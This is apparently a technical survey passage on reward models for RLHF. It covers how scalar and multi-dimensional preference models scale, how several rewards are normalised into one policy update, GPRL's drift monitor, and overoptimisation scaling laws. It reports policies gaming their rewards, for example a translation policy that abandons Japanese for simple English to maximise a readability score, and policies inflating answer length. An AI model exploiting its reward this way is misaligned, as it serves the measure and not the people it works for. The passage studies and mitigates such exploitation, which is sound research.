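| Training data | 7B, objective | 72B, objective | 7B, human choices | 72B, human choices |
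|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 67.3 | 69.7 | 63.3 | 64.8 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 68.1 | 72.2 | 63.2 | 65.1 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 72.4 | 78.1 | 66.2 | 68.1 |

A tenfold increase in backbone size added 2.4 to 5.7 points on the objective tests, where an answer can be right or wrong. The gain was larger with more training data. On human choices, the same increase added no more than 2 points.

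*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports results for scalar models at seven sizes, all trained on the same 26 million curated pairs. The table gives each model's average over seven benchmarks, along with its scores on RewardBench and on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench.

| Backbone | Average of seven benchmarks | RewardBench | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 85.2 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 90.3 | 59.7 |
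| Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 93.4 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 93.7 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 89.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 93.0 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 96.4 | 86.5 |

Accuracy gains shrink with size in the Qwen3 models, from 4.3 to 2.6 to 1.5 points between successive sizes, but grow in the Llama models, from 4.8 to 8.7 points. A researcher who tested only one family could therefore draw either conclusion about scale, depending on the family. The two 8B models differ by 6.5 points, more than the 1.7B and 8B Qwen3 models do.

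Data quality mattered at least as much as model size. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, while adding curated pairs kept raising the scores. The 1.7B model also beat INF-ORM, a 70B scalar model, on five of the seven benchmarks.

### Why the gap might shrink

The GPM results are the main evidence that the gap shrinks, but they cover only two model sizes, from different families, so they cannot show why. A weak 2B baseline is one plausible explanation, and there are at least three others.

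Larger backbones already have better features. Extra outputs or additional kinds of label may help a small scalar model that fails to separate length from quality, but a larger model can learn the distinction from pairwise labels alone. Wang, Lin and colleagues observed this kind of learning. Early in training, their models were right on 82 per cent of the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57 per cent of the others. Accuracy on those other pairs then climbed steadily, and length tended to have less influence on larger models.

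Better features do not make all extra training redundant. In the HelpSteer2 experiment, starting from a model already trained on StackExchange improved the objective scores by 2.6 points at 7B and 5.2 at 72B. With the 800,000 RLHFlow pairs, the benefit fell from 1.6 points to 0.8. Similarly, the gains from SMORM's joint training grew between 2B and 7B on the smaller combination of data and shrank on the larger one. In both cases, the extra training was less useful at the larger model size only when there were already plenty of pairs. GPM's dataset of 80,000 pairs falls between the small and large datasets in these comparisons.

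Better features also cannot explain why GPM did worse than Bradley-Terry on reasoning at 8B, because they could only reduce GPM's advantage to zero. GPM did worse in all 16 versions, which suggests that the vector head itself lowers reasoning accuracy, at least with these training settings.

Another possible explanation is a ceiling on benchmark accuracy. When a model already scores near the top of a benchmark, the pairs it still gets wrong may be mislabelled or too hard for any model of that size. Measuring improvement as the share of errors removed adjusts for there being fewer errors left, but not for those errors being harder to fix.

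Mislabelling does not seem to be the main problem. Ahrabian and colleagues had three doctoral students judge each of 50 RewardBench pairs drawn from those that their ten best models most often got wrong. The majority judgement matched the benchmark's label for 98 per cent of the pairs. The Skywork 8B scalar model's score of 96.4 also shows that 8B models can score well above 91.9. Some differences between models are still hard to see on RewardBench, though. Between 4B and 8B, the Qwen3 models gained only 0.3 points on it but 2.2 on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and 2.7 on RewardBench 2. The RewardBench scores alone don't show whether GPM's advantage at 8B would be larger on those tests.

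The labels may contain few separate qualities, which would limit what extra dimensions can add. Averaged over the designs, a one-plane GPM scored 91.2 at 8B and a four-plane one 90.9, so the extra planes learned nothing useful from these pairs. The 2B and 8B models were trained on the same labels, so the labels can explain a change with size only in combination with the larger model's better features. A second number might help a small model make up for poor features but add little to a large one that has already learned the single main scale the labels support.

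Human ratings of correctness and helpfulness seem to become more closely correlated as the rated responses improve. Wang, Dong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, up from 0.85 in the original HelpSteer, whose responses came from a weaker language model. They suggest that when nearly every response is coherent, helpfulness depends largely on factual accuracy. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06.

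## Turning several scores into one policy update

A policy-gradient step multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by one number, the advantage. A reward model may give a response several scores, but the policy can only become more or less likely to write it. Every training method therefore has to combine the scores at some stage, and the choice of stage can change which responses the policy learns to write.

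### Combining before or after normalisation

Developers can postpone the choice by training several policies. Rewarded Soups fine-tunes a separate policy on each reward, then averages the policies' weights in any proportions the developer wants. MODPO, a multi-objective form of direct preference optimisation, trains one policy for each weighting of the objectives. Both methods give developers a range of trade-offs to choose from. But Umer and colleagues point out that each policy still optimises a single combination of rewards, so it can exploit errors in that combination.

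With a single policy, a developer can add the weighted rewards first, R = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ, and give GRPO the total to normalise. Or they can normalise each reward within the group first and then add:

advantage = Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − meanᵢ) / standard deviationᵢ

Normalising first also gives a weighted sum of the raw rewards, minus a constant, where each reward's weight is wᵢ / standard deviationᵢ. Within one group, it therefore ranks responses exactly as a scalar reward with those weights would. The weights change from prompt to prompt because the standard deviations do. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same weights for the objective that the policy gradient follows, if the group statistics are treated as constants.

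Adding the rewards before normalising them keeps the developer's weights but lets the reward with the widest spread dominate. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (*MO-GRPO*, 2025) calculated how strongly each reward correlates with the advantage. For two uncorrelated, equally weighted rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

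They also found a case where one reward dominated training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for how easy the Japanese was to read. The readability scores varied more. When they added the rewards together before normalising them, the policy eventually stopped writing Japanese and paraphrased the source in simple English, which the readability formula scored at 0.99. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred this policy's output to the untrained model's only 35.6 per cent of the time, compared with 68.8 per cent for a policy trained with each reward normalised separately.

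### How GPRL computes an advantage

General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), which Umer and colleagues published in May 2026, applies separate normalisation to the General Preference Model (GPM), treating each of its planes as a separate reward:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, eight in the main experiments, and GPM computes a score for every pair in every plane.
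2. For each plane, GPRL averages a response's pair scores against the rest of the group.
3. It subtracts the plane's group mean from these averages and divides by the plane's standard deviation.
4. It adds the results across planes, using GPM's weights, to get one advantage per response.

The rest of the update is the same as in GRPO. The main experiments gave every plane a weight of 1.

Suppose a group has three responses, A, B and C, and the model has two planes with equal weights. In plane 1, A beats B by 0.30 and C by 0.70, so A's average margin is 0.50. B beats C by 0.50. The margins in plane 2 are much smaller. B beats A by 0.08, C beats A by 0.04, and B beats C by 0.02.

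| Response | Average in plane 1 | Average in plane 2 | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.06 | 1.01 | −0.22 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.32 |
| C | −0.60 | 0.01 | −1.36 | −1.10 |

Adding the scores before normalising ranks the responses A, B, C, because plane 2 barely affects the total. Normalising each plane before adding gives both planes equal influence and ranks the responses B, A, C. The update then discourages A, the response it reinforced most strongly when the scores were added first.

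Which ranking is better depends on why the scores in plane 2 are small. When rewards come from unrelated sources, such as a learned score and a pass-or-fail test, their relative sizes are arbitrary and a developer has to rescale them. But GPM's training fits the sum of the planes' raw scores to judges' choices, so a plane with small scores has little effect on the predicted preference. In the example, A's total pair score is 0.22 against B and 0.66 against C, so GPM predicts that judges would prefer A to either of the others, yet GPRL makes A less likely.

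GPRL's advantages also depend on how GPM divides its comparison into planes. Equally weighted planes can be mixed without changing the overall comparison, so two GPMs could score every pair of responses identically and still produce different updates under GPRL. Adding the raw scores first would give the same update for both.

### The normalisation ablation

Umer and colleagues tested separate normalisation by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an 8B GPM that had three planes. In the comparison run, they used a single mean and standard deviation pooled across all planes. Within a plane, one response's win is another's equal loss, so each plane's averages already sum to zero over the group. Pooled normalisation therefore only divides every score by the same number, and it ranks responses as the raw sum does. If the planes are uncorrelated, the two methods also produce advantages of the same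 typical size, which makes this a fair test of the order of normalising and combining.

| Normalisation | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Uncorrected win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each plane | 56.51 | 48.33 | 1,600 |
| Pooled across planes | 52.34 | 47.86 | 2,104 |

Umer and colleagues describe the lengths as token counts, but they are probably character counts, which AlpacaEval normally uses. Training responses were limited to 512 tokens.

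The uncorrected win rates differ by only half a point. Separate normalisation mainly produced shorter answers, so correcting for length gave it a four-point lead. With a 2B GPM the lead was similar, at 51.08 to 47.13. Umer and colleagues suggest that the plane with the largest raw scores tends to favour length and dominates under pooled normalisation. They did not measure which plane favoured length or report how much scores vary between repeated runs.

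### Separate normalisation with other rewards

Most of the other evidence comes from rewards that a program can check. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, ICML 2026) normalises each reward within the group, adds the results and then normalises again over the whole batch, so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

Their argument starts from an example with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, where one response fails both tests. Adding the rewards before normalising gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, whether the other response passes one test or both. Normalising each reward before adding gives −1.41 and 1.41 when it passes both. The ranking of the two responses doesn't change, but the prompt has more influence on the update.

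In a further example, Liu, Dong and colleagues wrongly say that normalising first would separate three responses that each pass exactly one of the two tests. Adding first gives all three an advantage of zero because their totals are equal. Normalising first does the same when the weights are equal, because any response that passes one test fails the other, so its two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that adding first discards information about how a total was made up. Normalising first also discards information, since it too ends in a single number, but it gives a different set of responses the same advantage.

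GDPO usually did better than GRPO in experiments. On a tool-use benchmark, a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and its formatting was correct 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also distinguish passing one test from passing two, but the model trained that way never learned the required format.

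Liu, Dong and colleagues also compared normalisation with another way of combining rewards. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. One version gave a length reward to any short answer, and another gave it only to short answers that were correct. The table shows results on AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Length reward | GRPO accuracy (%) | GRPO answers over the limit (%) | GDPO accuracy (%) | GDPO answers over the limit (%) |
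|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Only for correct short answers | 53.3 | 29.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |

Making the length reward conditional on correctness improved accuracy about as much as changing the normalisation did, though more answers exceeded the length limit. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect, because the policy still learned the easier objective first. With the condition, a short wrong answer earns nothing for being short, which is a priority no fixed weighted sum can express. A developer with an attribute model could do the same by rewarding brevity only when predicted correctness is high.

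Other comparisons are less favourable to separate normalisation. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 coding models of four sizes with seven rewards. GDPO and GRPO differed by no more than 0.2 points in average accuracy at 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at 7B. CorrGRPO beat both at every size, and its lead over GRPO ranged from 0.8 to 4.2 points. It adds the rewards first and changes only the number that GRPO divides by, so it ranks the responses in each group exactly as GRPO does. This suggests that GRPO's weakness with several rewards may lie partly in how much influence each prompt gets.

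Reports from individual training projects also disagree about whether separate normalisation helps. *LightningRL* (2026) trains diffusion language models to be accurate while generating many tokens in parallel. Removing separate normalisation made its training noisier and slower, and lowered peak performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes four variants of separate normalisation, none of which beat a scalar reward that made the secondary rewards conditional on correctness. One of those runs crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the results are weak evidence against separate normalisation itself.

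Developers of image generators have used separate normalisation with learned preference rewards. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a Bradley-Terry preference score with a checklist of whether the image matches the prompt. Training on either reward alone lowered the other, but training on both with GDPO raised both. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) also normalises its three rewards separately. It adds prompt-dependent gates and a veto against images that exploit the rewards, which suggests that its developers didn't consider normalisation a sufficient safeguard.

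### The drift monitor and its controller

GPRL also uses the separate planes to look for signs that the policy is exploiting one of them. At each point in training, it measures how much the responses in a group vary in each plane, using the average pair scores before normalisation. A plane's share is its variance divided by the total:

share of plane l = variance in plane l / sum of the variances in all planes

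The drift is the KL divergence between the current shares and those at the start of training. It is zero if the shares haven't changed.

Suppose three planes start with equal shares of the variance, and later one has 70 per cent and the others have 15 per cent each. The drift is then 0.28, above the default threshold of 0.2, so the controller applies a multiplier to each plane's weight. Each multiplier is the square root of the ratio of the plane's starting share to its current share, rescaled so that the three average 1. The dominant plane's multiplier is 0.56, and the other two are 1.22. The controller also multiplies the KL penalty β by 1.5.

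If the controller raises β at every step, β can climb from its initial 0.01 to its ceiling of 0.2 in eight steps. Once the drift falls below the threshold, β shrinks by 1 per cent per step, so falling from 0.2 back to 0.01 takes about 300 steps. The plane weights move back towards their original values at the same rate.

Shares of variance have a weakness as a warning. While a policy is learning to write longer answers, response lengths vary within a group, so a plane that favours length has a high variance. Once all the responses are long, they score about the same in that plane and its variance falls. The change in shares may still push the drift over the threshold, but the controller would then raise the weight on the plane that the policy has already exploited.

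The shares can also change for good reasons, such as the policy learning what the prompts call for. This may be why a very low threshold did badly. Umer and colleagues tried several thresholds with the 8B GPM:

| Drift threshold | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Drift at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.44 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 55.21 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 56.51 | 0.03 |
| 0.40 | 55.62 | 0.08 |
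| Controller off | 52.84 | 0.11 |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. Without the controller, the drift ended at only 0.11, so a controller with a threshold of 0.4 should rarely, if ever, have activated. Yet the run with the controller scored 2.8 points higher than the run without it. The drift may have risen sharply before falling back. Otherwise, runs with effectively the same settings can differ by almost three points, and much of the four-point gain from separate normalisation could also be due to chance.

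### What Proposition 2 proves

Umer and colleagues offer a proposition to explain why GPRL resists exploitation. It compares a balanced policy with one that scores higher in one plane and lower in all the others. The second policy gets the lower total advantage if its weighted losses add up to more than its weighted gain. They prove this by subtracting one total from the other.

For example, suppose all three planes have a weight of 1, and the exploiting policy gains 1.0 in one plane and loses 0.6 in each of the others. Its total changes by 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so GPRL favours the balanced policy. If it loses only 0.4 in each, the total changes by +0.2 and GPRL favours the exploit. The proposition gives the condition for rejecting an exploit but doesn't show that the condition usually holds.

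It also doesn't separate GPRL from scalar rewards. Umer and colleagues contrast it with a scalar reward that gives the exploiting policy a higher score, so GRPO reinforces that policy. But a scalar reward that summed the same three quantities with the same weights would also change by −0.2 and penalize the exploit. GPRL also reduces the planes to one number before it updates the policy. The important difference is whether the reward model accounts for the losses, which it can do with a single score.

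Normalising each plane before combining them limits how much influence each one can have. In a group of eight, a response's normalised score in one plane cannot exceed √7, about 2.65, however large its raw score. A policy therefore cannot make one plane dominate the update just by producing responses whose scores in that plane vary more widely.

This limits a flawed plane's influence but does not remove it. If one plane gives longer responses higher scores and length does not affect the other scores, longer responses still get a higher total on average, and the policy learns to write them.

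If the policy's average reward rises steadily, a scalar reward model does not show whether the gain comes from several qualities or only one. With separate planes, the variance shares may show that one plane has begun to account for most of the differences between responses. A developer could then stop the run and read some of those responses, even without using the automatic controller. Attribute models could provide the same kind of warning with named ratings.

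### Noisy and overlapping dimensions

The drawback of giving every dimension equal influence is that uninformative dimensions get as much as informative ones. Suppose eight answers to a mathematics problem are equally safe, and their scores in a safety plane differ by about 0.001 because of random error. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these differences count as much as the differences in correctness. If plane 2 in the three-response example contained only noise, normalising it would have turned A from the most favoured response into a discouraged one for no reason.

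*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO with a single reward. Dividing by the standard deviation puts a lower bound on the gradient noise, and this bound is inversely proportional to the reward variance. If the standard deviation is ten times smaller and nothing else changes, the bound is a hundred times higher.

Pass-or-fail rewards largely avoid this problem. If all the responses pass or all fail, the standard deviation is zero and the reward contributes nothing. Olaleye and colleagues note that with four responses, the standard deviation is otherwise either 0.50 or 0.58, so normalising hardly changes the reward's weight from prompt to prompt. Learned scores almost never tie, and their spread can be arbitrarily small. Much of GDPO's evidence comes from pass-or-fail rewards, so it provides little information about how well separate normalisation works with a reward model's continuous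 scores.

Umer and colleagues acknowledge that normalisation can amplify biases in GPM, and suggest that using more than three planes did not help because the extra planes were noisy. A developer could reduce the problem by setting a minimum for the standard deviation, so that scores stay close to zero in a plane where the responses barely differ. Turning GPM's gate back on might also help.

Correlated rewards cause a different problem, because adding them counts whatever they share more than once. In HelpSteer2, for example, helpfulness and correctness are closely correlated. If a developer normalises these two scores and verbosity, then adds all three with equal weights, helpfulness and correctness together account for about 80 per cent of the variance in the total, assuming verbosity is uncorrelated with both.

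*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) and Olaleye and colleagues address this by removing the correlations between the normalised rewards before adding them, a step known as whitening. In tool-use experiments with three or four rewards, Olaleye and colleagues' method reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs, but its accuracy on new problems was slightly lower.

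Whitening can reverse a reward by making its weight negative. Olaleye and colleagues proved that, for two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, this happens to the reward weighted b if their correlation exceeds 2ab / (a² + b²). They saw it happen when they trained a model on mathematics with almost identical rewards for accuracy and format, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. For weights of 1 on helpfulness and 0.5 on correctness, the threshold is 0.8. If the correlation during training were as high as the 0.94 in HelpSteer2, whitening would teach the policy to be less correct wherever that didn't reduce helpfulness.

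## Policy quality at different reward model sizes

Two sets of experiments trained the same policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using General Preference Model (GPM) and Bradley-Terry reward models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. In one set, GPM led to lower length-controlled win rates than Bradley-Terry at both sizes. In the other, which used GPRL, GPM led to much higher win rates, and the difference was larger at 8B.

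### GPM with SPPO and GPO

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used two related training methods. In both, the policy samples several responses to a prompt, the reward model compares them with one another, and each response gets its average result. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) averages the predicted probability of winning. General Preference Optimization (GPO), which they introduced alongside GPM, averages the pair score instead. GPO then trains the policy towards

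log(new probability / old probability) = average score / β

With β = 1, a response with an average score of 0.5 should become about 1.65 times as likely. By this stage, GPM's vectors have become one number per response. With a Bradley-Terry model, that number is the response's own score minus the group mean. The updated policy then generates new responses, and the process repeats.

The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 results after three iterations, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge. The untrained policy had a length-controlled win rate of 23.1 per cent and an average length of 1,959.

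| Method | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 2B Bradley-Terry | 40.0 | 42.1 | 2,136 |
| SPPO | 2B GPM | 36.1 | 45.6 | 2,498 |
| SPPO | 8B Bradley-Terry | 42.6 | 40.9 | 1,948 |
| SPPO | 8B GPM | 39.5 | 41.6 | 2,385 |
| GPO | 2B Bradley-Terry | 42.2 | 44.2 | 2,151 |
| GPO | 2B GPM | 37.7 | 48.3 | 2,582 |
| GPO | 8B Bradley-Terry | 40.4 | 38.6 | 1,969 |
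| GPO | 8B GPM | 39.0 | 41.5 | 3,249 |

Before correction for length, GPM won more comparisons in all four cases, by 0.7 to 4.1 points, but its policies wrote longer answers. After the correction, it trailed by 1.4 to 4.5 points. The deficit was smaller at 8B with both methods. After one training iteration, GPM had still been ahead on the length-controlled measure in two of the four cases.

With GPO and the 8B reward models, the length-controlled win rate fell between the second and third iterations, from 41.8 to 40.4 per cent for the policy trained with Bradley-Terry and from 40.8 to 39.0 per cent for the one trained with GPM. The GPM policy's answers also grew in length by half. This looks like overoptimisation, which GPM's extra dimensions did not prevent.

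Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may give more credit to comprehensive answers, in which case the length correction could penalise useful detail. Their MT-Bench results are evidence against this for the longest answers. In this benchmark, GPT-4 gives answers to 80 multi-turn questions a score out of 10, with no correction for length. The policy trained with GPO and the 8B GPM scored 7.54, below both its Bradley-Terry counterpart (8.26) and the untrained policy (8.03). The other three GPM policies scored 8.12, within 0.13 of their counterparts.

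They also tried dividing the policy's update by the length of the response. After one iteration with 2B reward models, the GPM and Bradley-Terry policies both scored about 45.5 per cent on the length-controlled measure, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. These scores were about 10 and 8 points lower, respectively, than with ordinary GPO, and the answers were no shorter.

The scores depended heavily on the judge. When GPT-4o-mini judged the policies from the table, the length-controlled win rate for GPO with the 2B Bradley-Terry model rose from 42.2 to 71.8 per cent. GPM still trailed in all four cases, by 6.0 and 7.2 points at 2B and by 2.1 and 0.1 at 8B.

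### GPRL against GRPO with Bradley-Terry

Umer and colleagues started from the same policy and trained new reward models on the Skywork preference pairs, again with Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B backbones. They compared GPRL, which normalises each of GPM's planes separately, with ordinary GRPO using a Bradley-Terry score. The table shows results after three passes (epochs) through the training prompts.

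| Reward model size | Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | GRPO with Bradley-Terry | 39.87 | 38.21 | 1,925 |
| 2B | GPRL with GPM | 51.08 | 45.21 | 1,699 |
| 8B | GRPO with Bradley-Terry | 41.92 | 40.51 | 1,893 |
| 8B | GPRL with GPM | 56.51 | 48.33 | 1,600 |

GPRL's lead on the length-controlled measure grew from 11.2 points at 2B to 14.6 at 8B. It also led on raw win rate, by 7.0 points at 2B and 7.8 at 8B, and its answers were shorter.

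For GRPO with the 8B Bradley-Terry model, the paper reports 41.92 in the results table and main text but 43.18 in an appendix passage. Umer and colleagues say that GRPO peaked before the third epoch, so 43.18 might come from an earlier point in training. The table of results by epoch contains no GRPO runs, so the figure can't be checked there. Using 43.18 would reduce the 8B lead to 13.3 points, which is still larger than the lead at 2B.

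The early peak also makes the comparison somewhat unfair to GRPO, because a developer monitoring the run could have kept the better, earlier policy. But the early peak probably does not explain most of the gap. GPRL had already reached 49.8 per cent after one epoch with the 8B reward model, so GRPO would have had to peak eight points above its reported score to match it.

Umer and colleagues tested the 8B versions on three more benchmarks, and GPRL led on all of them:

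- On MT-Bench, it scored 8.33 against 7.69.
- On WildBench, which uses 1,024 real user requests, it scored 37.98 against 35.41.
- On Arena-Hard v2, a set of 500 difficult prompts, it won 1.3 per cent of comparisons against 0.8. That is a difference of two or three prompts.

For a policy trained with GPO and an 8B GPM, Umer and colleagues report an MT-Bench score of 8.03, while Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report 7.54. This difference limits what can be concluded from the first result.

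It is hard to explain why GPM did so much better with GPRL than with GPO. Normalising each plane separately is only part of the reason. When Umer and colleagues pooled the normalisation across planes, which ranks responses by their summed scores much as GPO does, the 8B GPM still produced a policy with a length-controlled win rate of 52.3 per cent, compared with 39.0 per cent under GPO.

Other differences in training could have contributed to the reversal. GPRL samples new responses at every step, whereas GPO works through a fixed batch before sampling again. GPRL also limited training responses to 512 tokens, which restricts how far a policy can exploit a preference for length. But GRPO with Bradley-Terry shared both features and did no better than Bradley-Terry with SPPO. The reason for the reversal will remain unclear until somebody tests GPM and Bradley-Terry with all these methods in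 one set-up.

The comparison covers only one policy, one preference dataset and one AI judge per benchmark. The 2B and 8B reward models have backbones from different companies, and only the 8B one comes from the same family as the policy. Malik and colleagues found that using a reward model from a different family than the policy can produce poor policies, so any difference in results between 2B and 8B may be partly due to model family rather than size.

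### How much the extra planes add

Umer and colleagues also varied k, the number of planes in GPM. With one plane, GPRL reduces to GRPO with each response scored by the average of its pair scores. The table gives length-controlled win rates after three epochs.

| Reward | 2B (%) | 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, with GRPO | 39.87 | 41.92 |
| GPM, k = 1 | 39.92 | 44.21 |
| GPM, k = 2 | 47.30 | 51.86 |
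| GPM, k = 3 | 51.08 | 56.51 |
| GPM, k = 4 | 50.62 | 56.18 |
| GPM, k = 6 | 49.81 | 55.74 |

Going from one plane to three added 11.2 points at 2B and 12.3 at 8B. Beyond three planes, the scores fell slightly at both sizes. Umer and colleagues attribute this to the Skywork data, which they think contains only a few separate qualities.

The benefit of the extra planes therefore grew by 1.1 points with reward model size, while GPRL's total lead over GRPO grew by 3.4. The remaining 2.2 points come from the one-plane version, which tied with Bradley-Terry at 2B but beat it by 2.3 points at 8B. If the correct GRPO score is 43.18, the one-plane version contributes about one point instead of 2.2.

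Part of the gain from extra planes comes from GPRL's drift controller, which reweights the planes and raises the KL penalty when one plane begins to dominate. The controller cannot act with only one plane (k = 1), because that plane always accounts for all the variance. By the third epoch, the controller had added 3.95 points at 2B and 3.67 at 8B. Without it, three planes scored higher than one by 7.2 points at 2B and 8.6 at 8B.

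Some of the controller's benefit may not require several planes. A developer could also raise the KL penalty during training with a scalar reward, but Umer and colleagues report no such GRPO run, so their results do not separate the effect of the higher penalty from the effect of reweighting the planes.

At 2B, the run without the controller and the run with pooled normalisation have the same length-controlled win rate, 47.13 per cent, although their average lengths are 1,864 and 2,168. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, so the 2B figures warrant caution.

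### Five epochs of training

Longer training shows whether a policy keeps improving or starts to exploit its reward model. Umer and colleagues ran GPRL with three planes for five epochs, both with and without the controller. The table gives length-controlled win rates as percentages.

| Epoch | 2B, without controller | 2B, with controller | 8B, without controller | 8B, with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
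| 1 | 45.39 | 45.62 | 49.74 | 49.83 |
| 2 | 48.62 | 48.93 | 55.92 | 53.96 |
| 3 | 47.13 | 51.08 | 52.84 | 56.51 |
| 4 | 43.85 | 50.81 | 51.46 | 56.84 |
| 5 | 39.27 | 50.18 | 47.82 | 56.47 |

Without the controller, both policies peaked at the second epoch and then declined, by 9.4 points at 2B and 8.1 at 8B. By the fifth epoch, the 2B run scored lower than GRPO with Bradley-Terry had at the third. Separate planes and separate normalisation were therefore not enough to prevent overoptimisation.

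With the controller, both runs stayed within a point of their peak. At 8B, however, stopping early would have worked almost as well, since the best score without the controller was 55.92, less than a point below the best score with it. At 2B, the gap was 2.5 points. The controller's clearest advantage is that a developer does not need to know when to stop training.

The 8B runs also suggest how much scores vary by chance. Without the controller, the drift at the end of the second epoch was 0.04, far below the threshold of 0.2 at which the controller acts. Unless the drift had risen and fallen again earlier, the runs with and without the controller had the same effective settings until then, yet their scores differed by two points. Variation of this size is too small to explain leads of 11 and 15 points. The growth in the lead from 11.2 to 14.6 is less certain, because it depends on four separate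 runs, each of which could be off by a point or two.

### SMORM with PPO and best-of-N

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested SMORM, which trains a Bradley-Terry head and an attribute head on one backbone. They compared reward models built on Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, using Gemma-2B as the policy. They trained the policy with PPO on prompts from 20,000 Unified-Feedback examples. For best-of-N, they selected from up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 other prompts. The gold reward came from a 7B reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

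In the in-distribution tests, the reward models' preference pairs also came from Unified-Feedback. In the out-of-distribution tests, they came from Skywork, so the policy's prompts were unlike those used to train the reward models. SMORM used HelpSteer2's attribute ratings in both sets of tests. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe the results as trends in the gold reward and give no numerical scores.

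In distribution, PPO with the Bradley-Terry model raised the gold reward slowly at first and then lowered it, while the proxy reward kept rising. With GRM, which adds a text-generation loss to the reward model's training, the gold reward rose faster but also declined later. With SMORM, it rose throughout. As the number of samples increased in best-of-N sampling with the 2B models, the gold reward fell under Bradley-Terry, levelled off under GRM and rose under SMORM.

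Out of distribution, the 2B results depended on whether PPO or best-of-N was used. GRM's gold reward rose with PPO but fell with best-of-N. ODIN, which has separate heads for quality and length, did the opposite. Averaging the scores of separately trained Bradley-Terry and attribute models worked well with PPO, but with best-of-N it did worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone. SMORM did best with both.

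At 7B, neither Bradley-Terry nor GRM showed clear overoptimisation out of distribution, although SMORM still scored higher. Larger scalar reward models may be harder to exploit, or the gold reward may have missed some of the exploitation. The gold model was also built on Mistral-7B, so a 7B proxy with the same backbone could share its mistakes. Without numbers, it is impossible to tell whether SMORM's lead over Bradley-Terry grew or shrank with model size.

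SMORM-F, which uses only the Bradley-Terry head, did about as well in these tests as the version that averages both heads. The policy benefited even though it was trained on an ordinary scalar score. This suggests that the gain came from the ratings' effect on the shared backbone, or simply from the additional data, since the Bradley-Terry baseline was not trained on HelpSteer2's ratings.

### Scaling laws for scalar reward models

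The rise and fall of the gold reward follows a regular pattern in scalar models. For best-of-N, Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted it with

gain in gold reward = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

Here α measures how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β measures how quickly errors in the proxy offset that rise. The gain peaks at d = α / (2β), where it equals α² / (4β). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25. Halving β doubles the peak gain and moves the peak to a KL divergence of 25, so a modest improvement in the reward model can allow much more optimisation.

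*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) summarises experiments in which larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores and overoptimisation changed smoothly with reward model size. Policy size made little difference, though the experiments included only two policy sizes. The results for GPRL without its controller are roughly consistent with the finding on reward model size, since the policy declined a little less with the 8B reward model than with the 2B one.

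Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. They treat the responses to a prompt as independent draws from a normal distribution of gold rewards, with standard deviation σ, and prove that no policy can gain more than

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

over the starting policy. K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

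The two terms have simple explanations. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, and choosing it produces a KL divergence of roughly log n, so a KL divergence of K limits the gain to σ√(2K). M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels give no information about other responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

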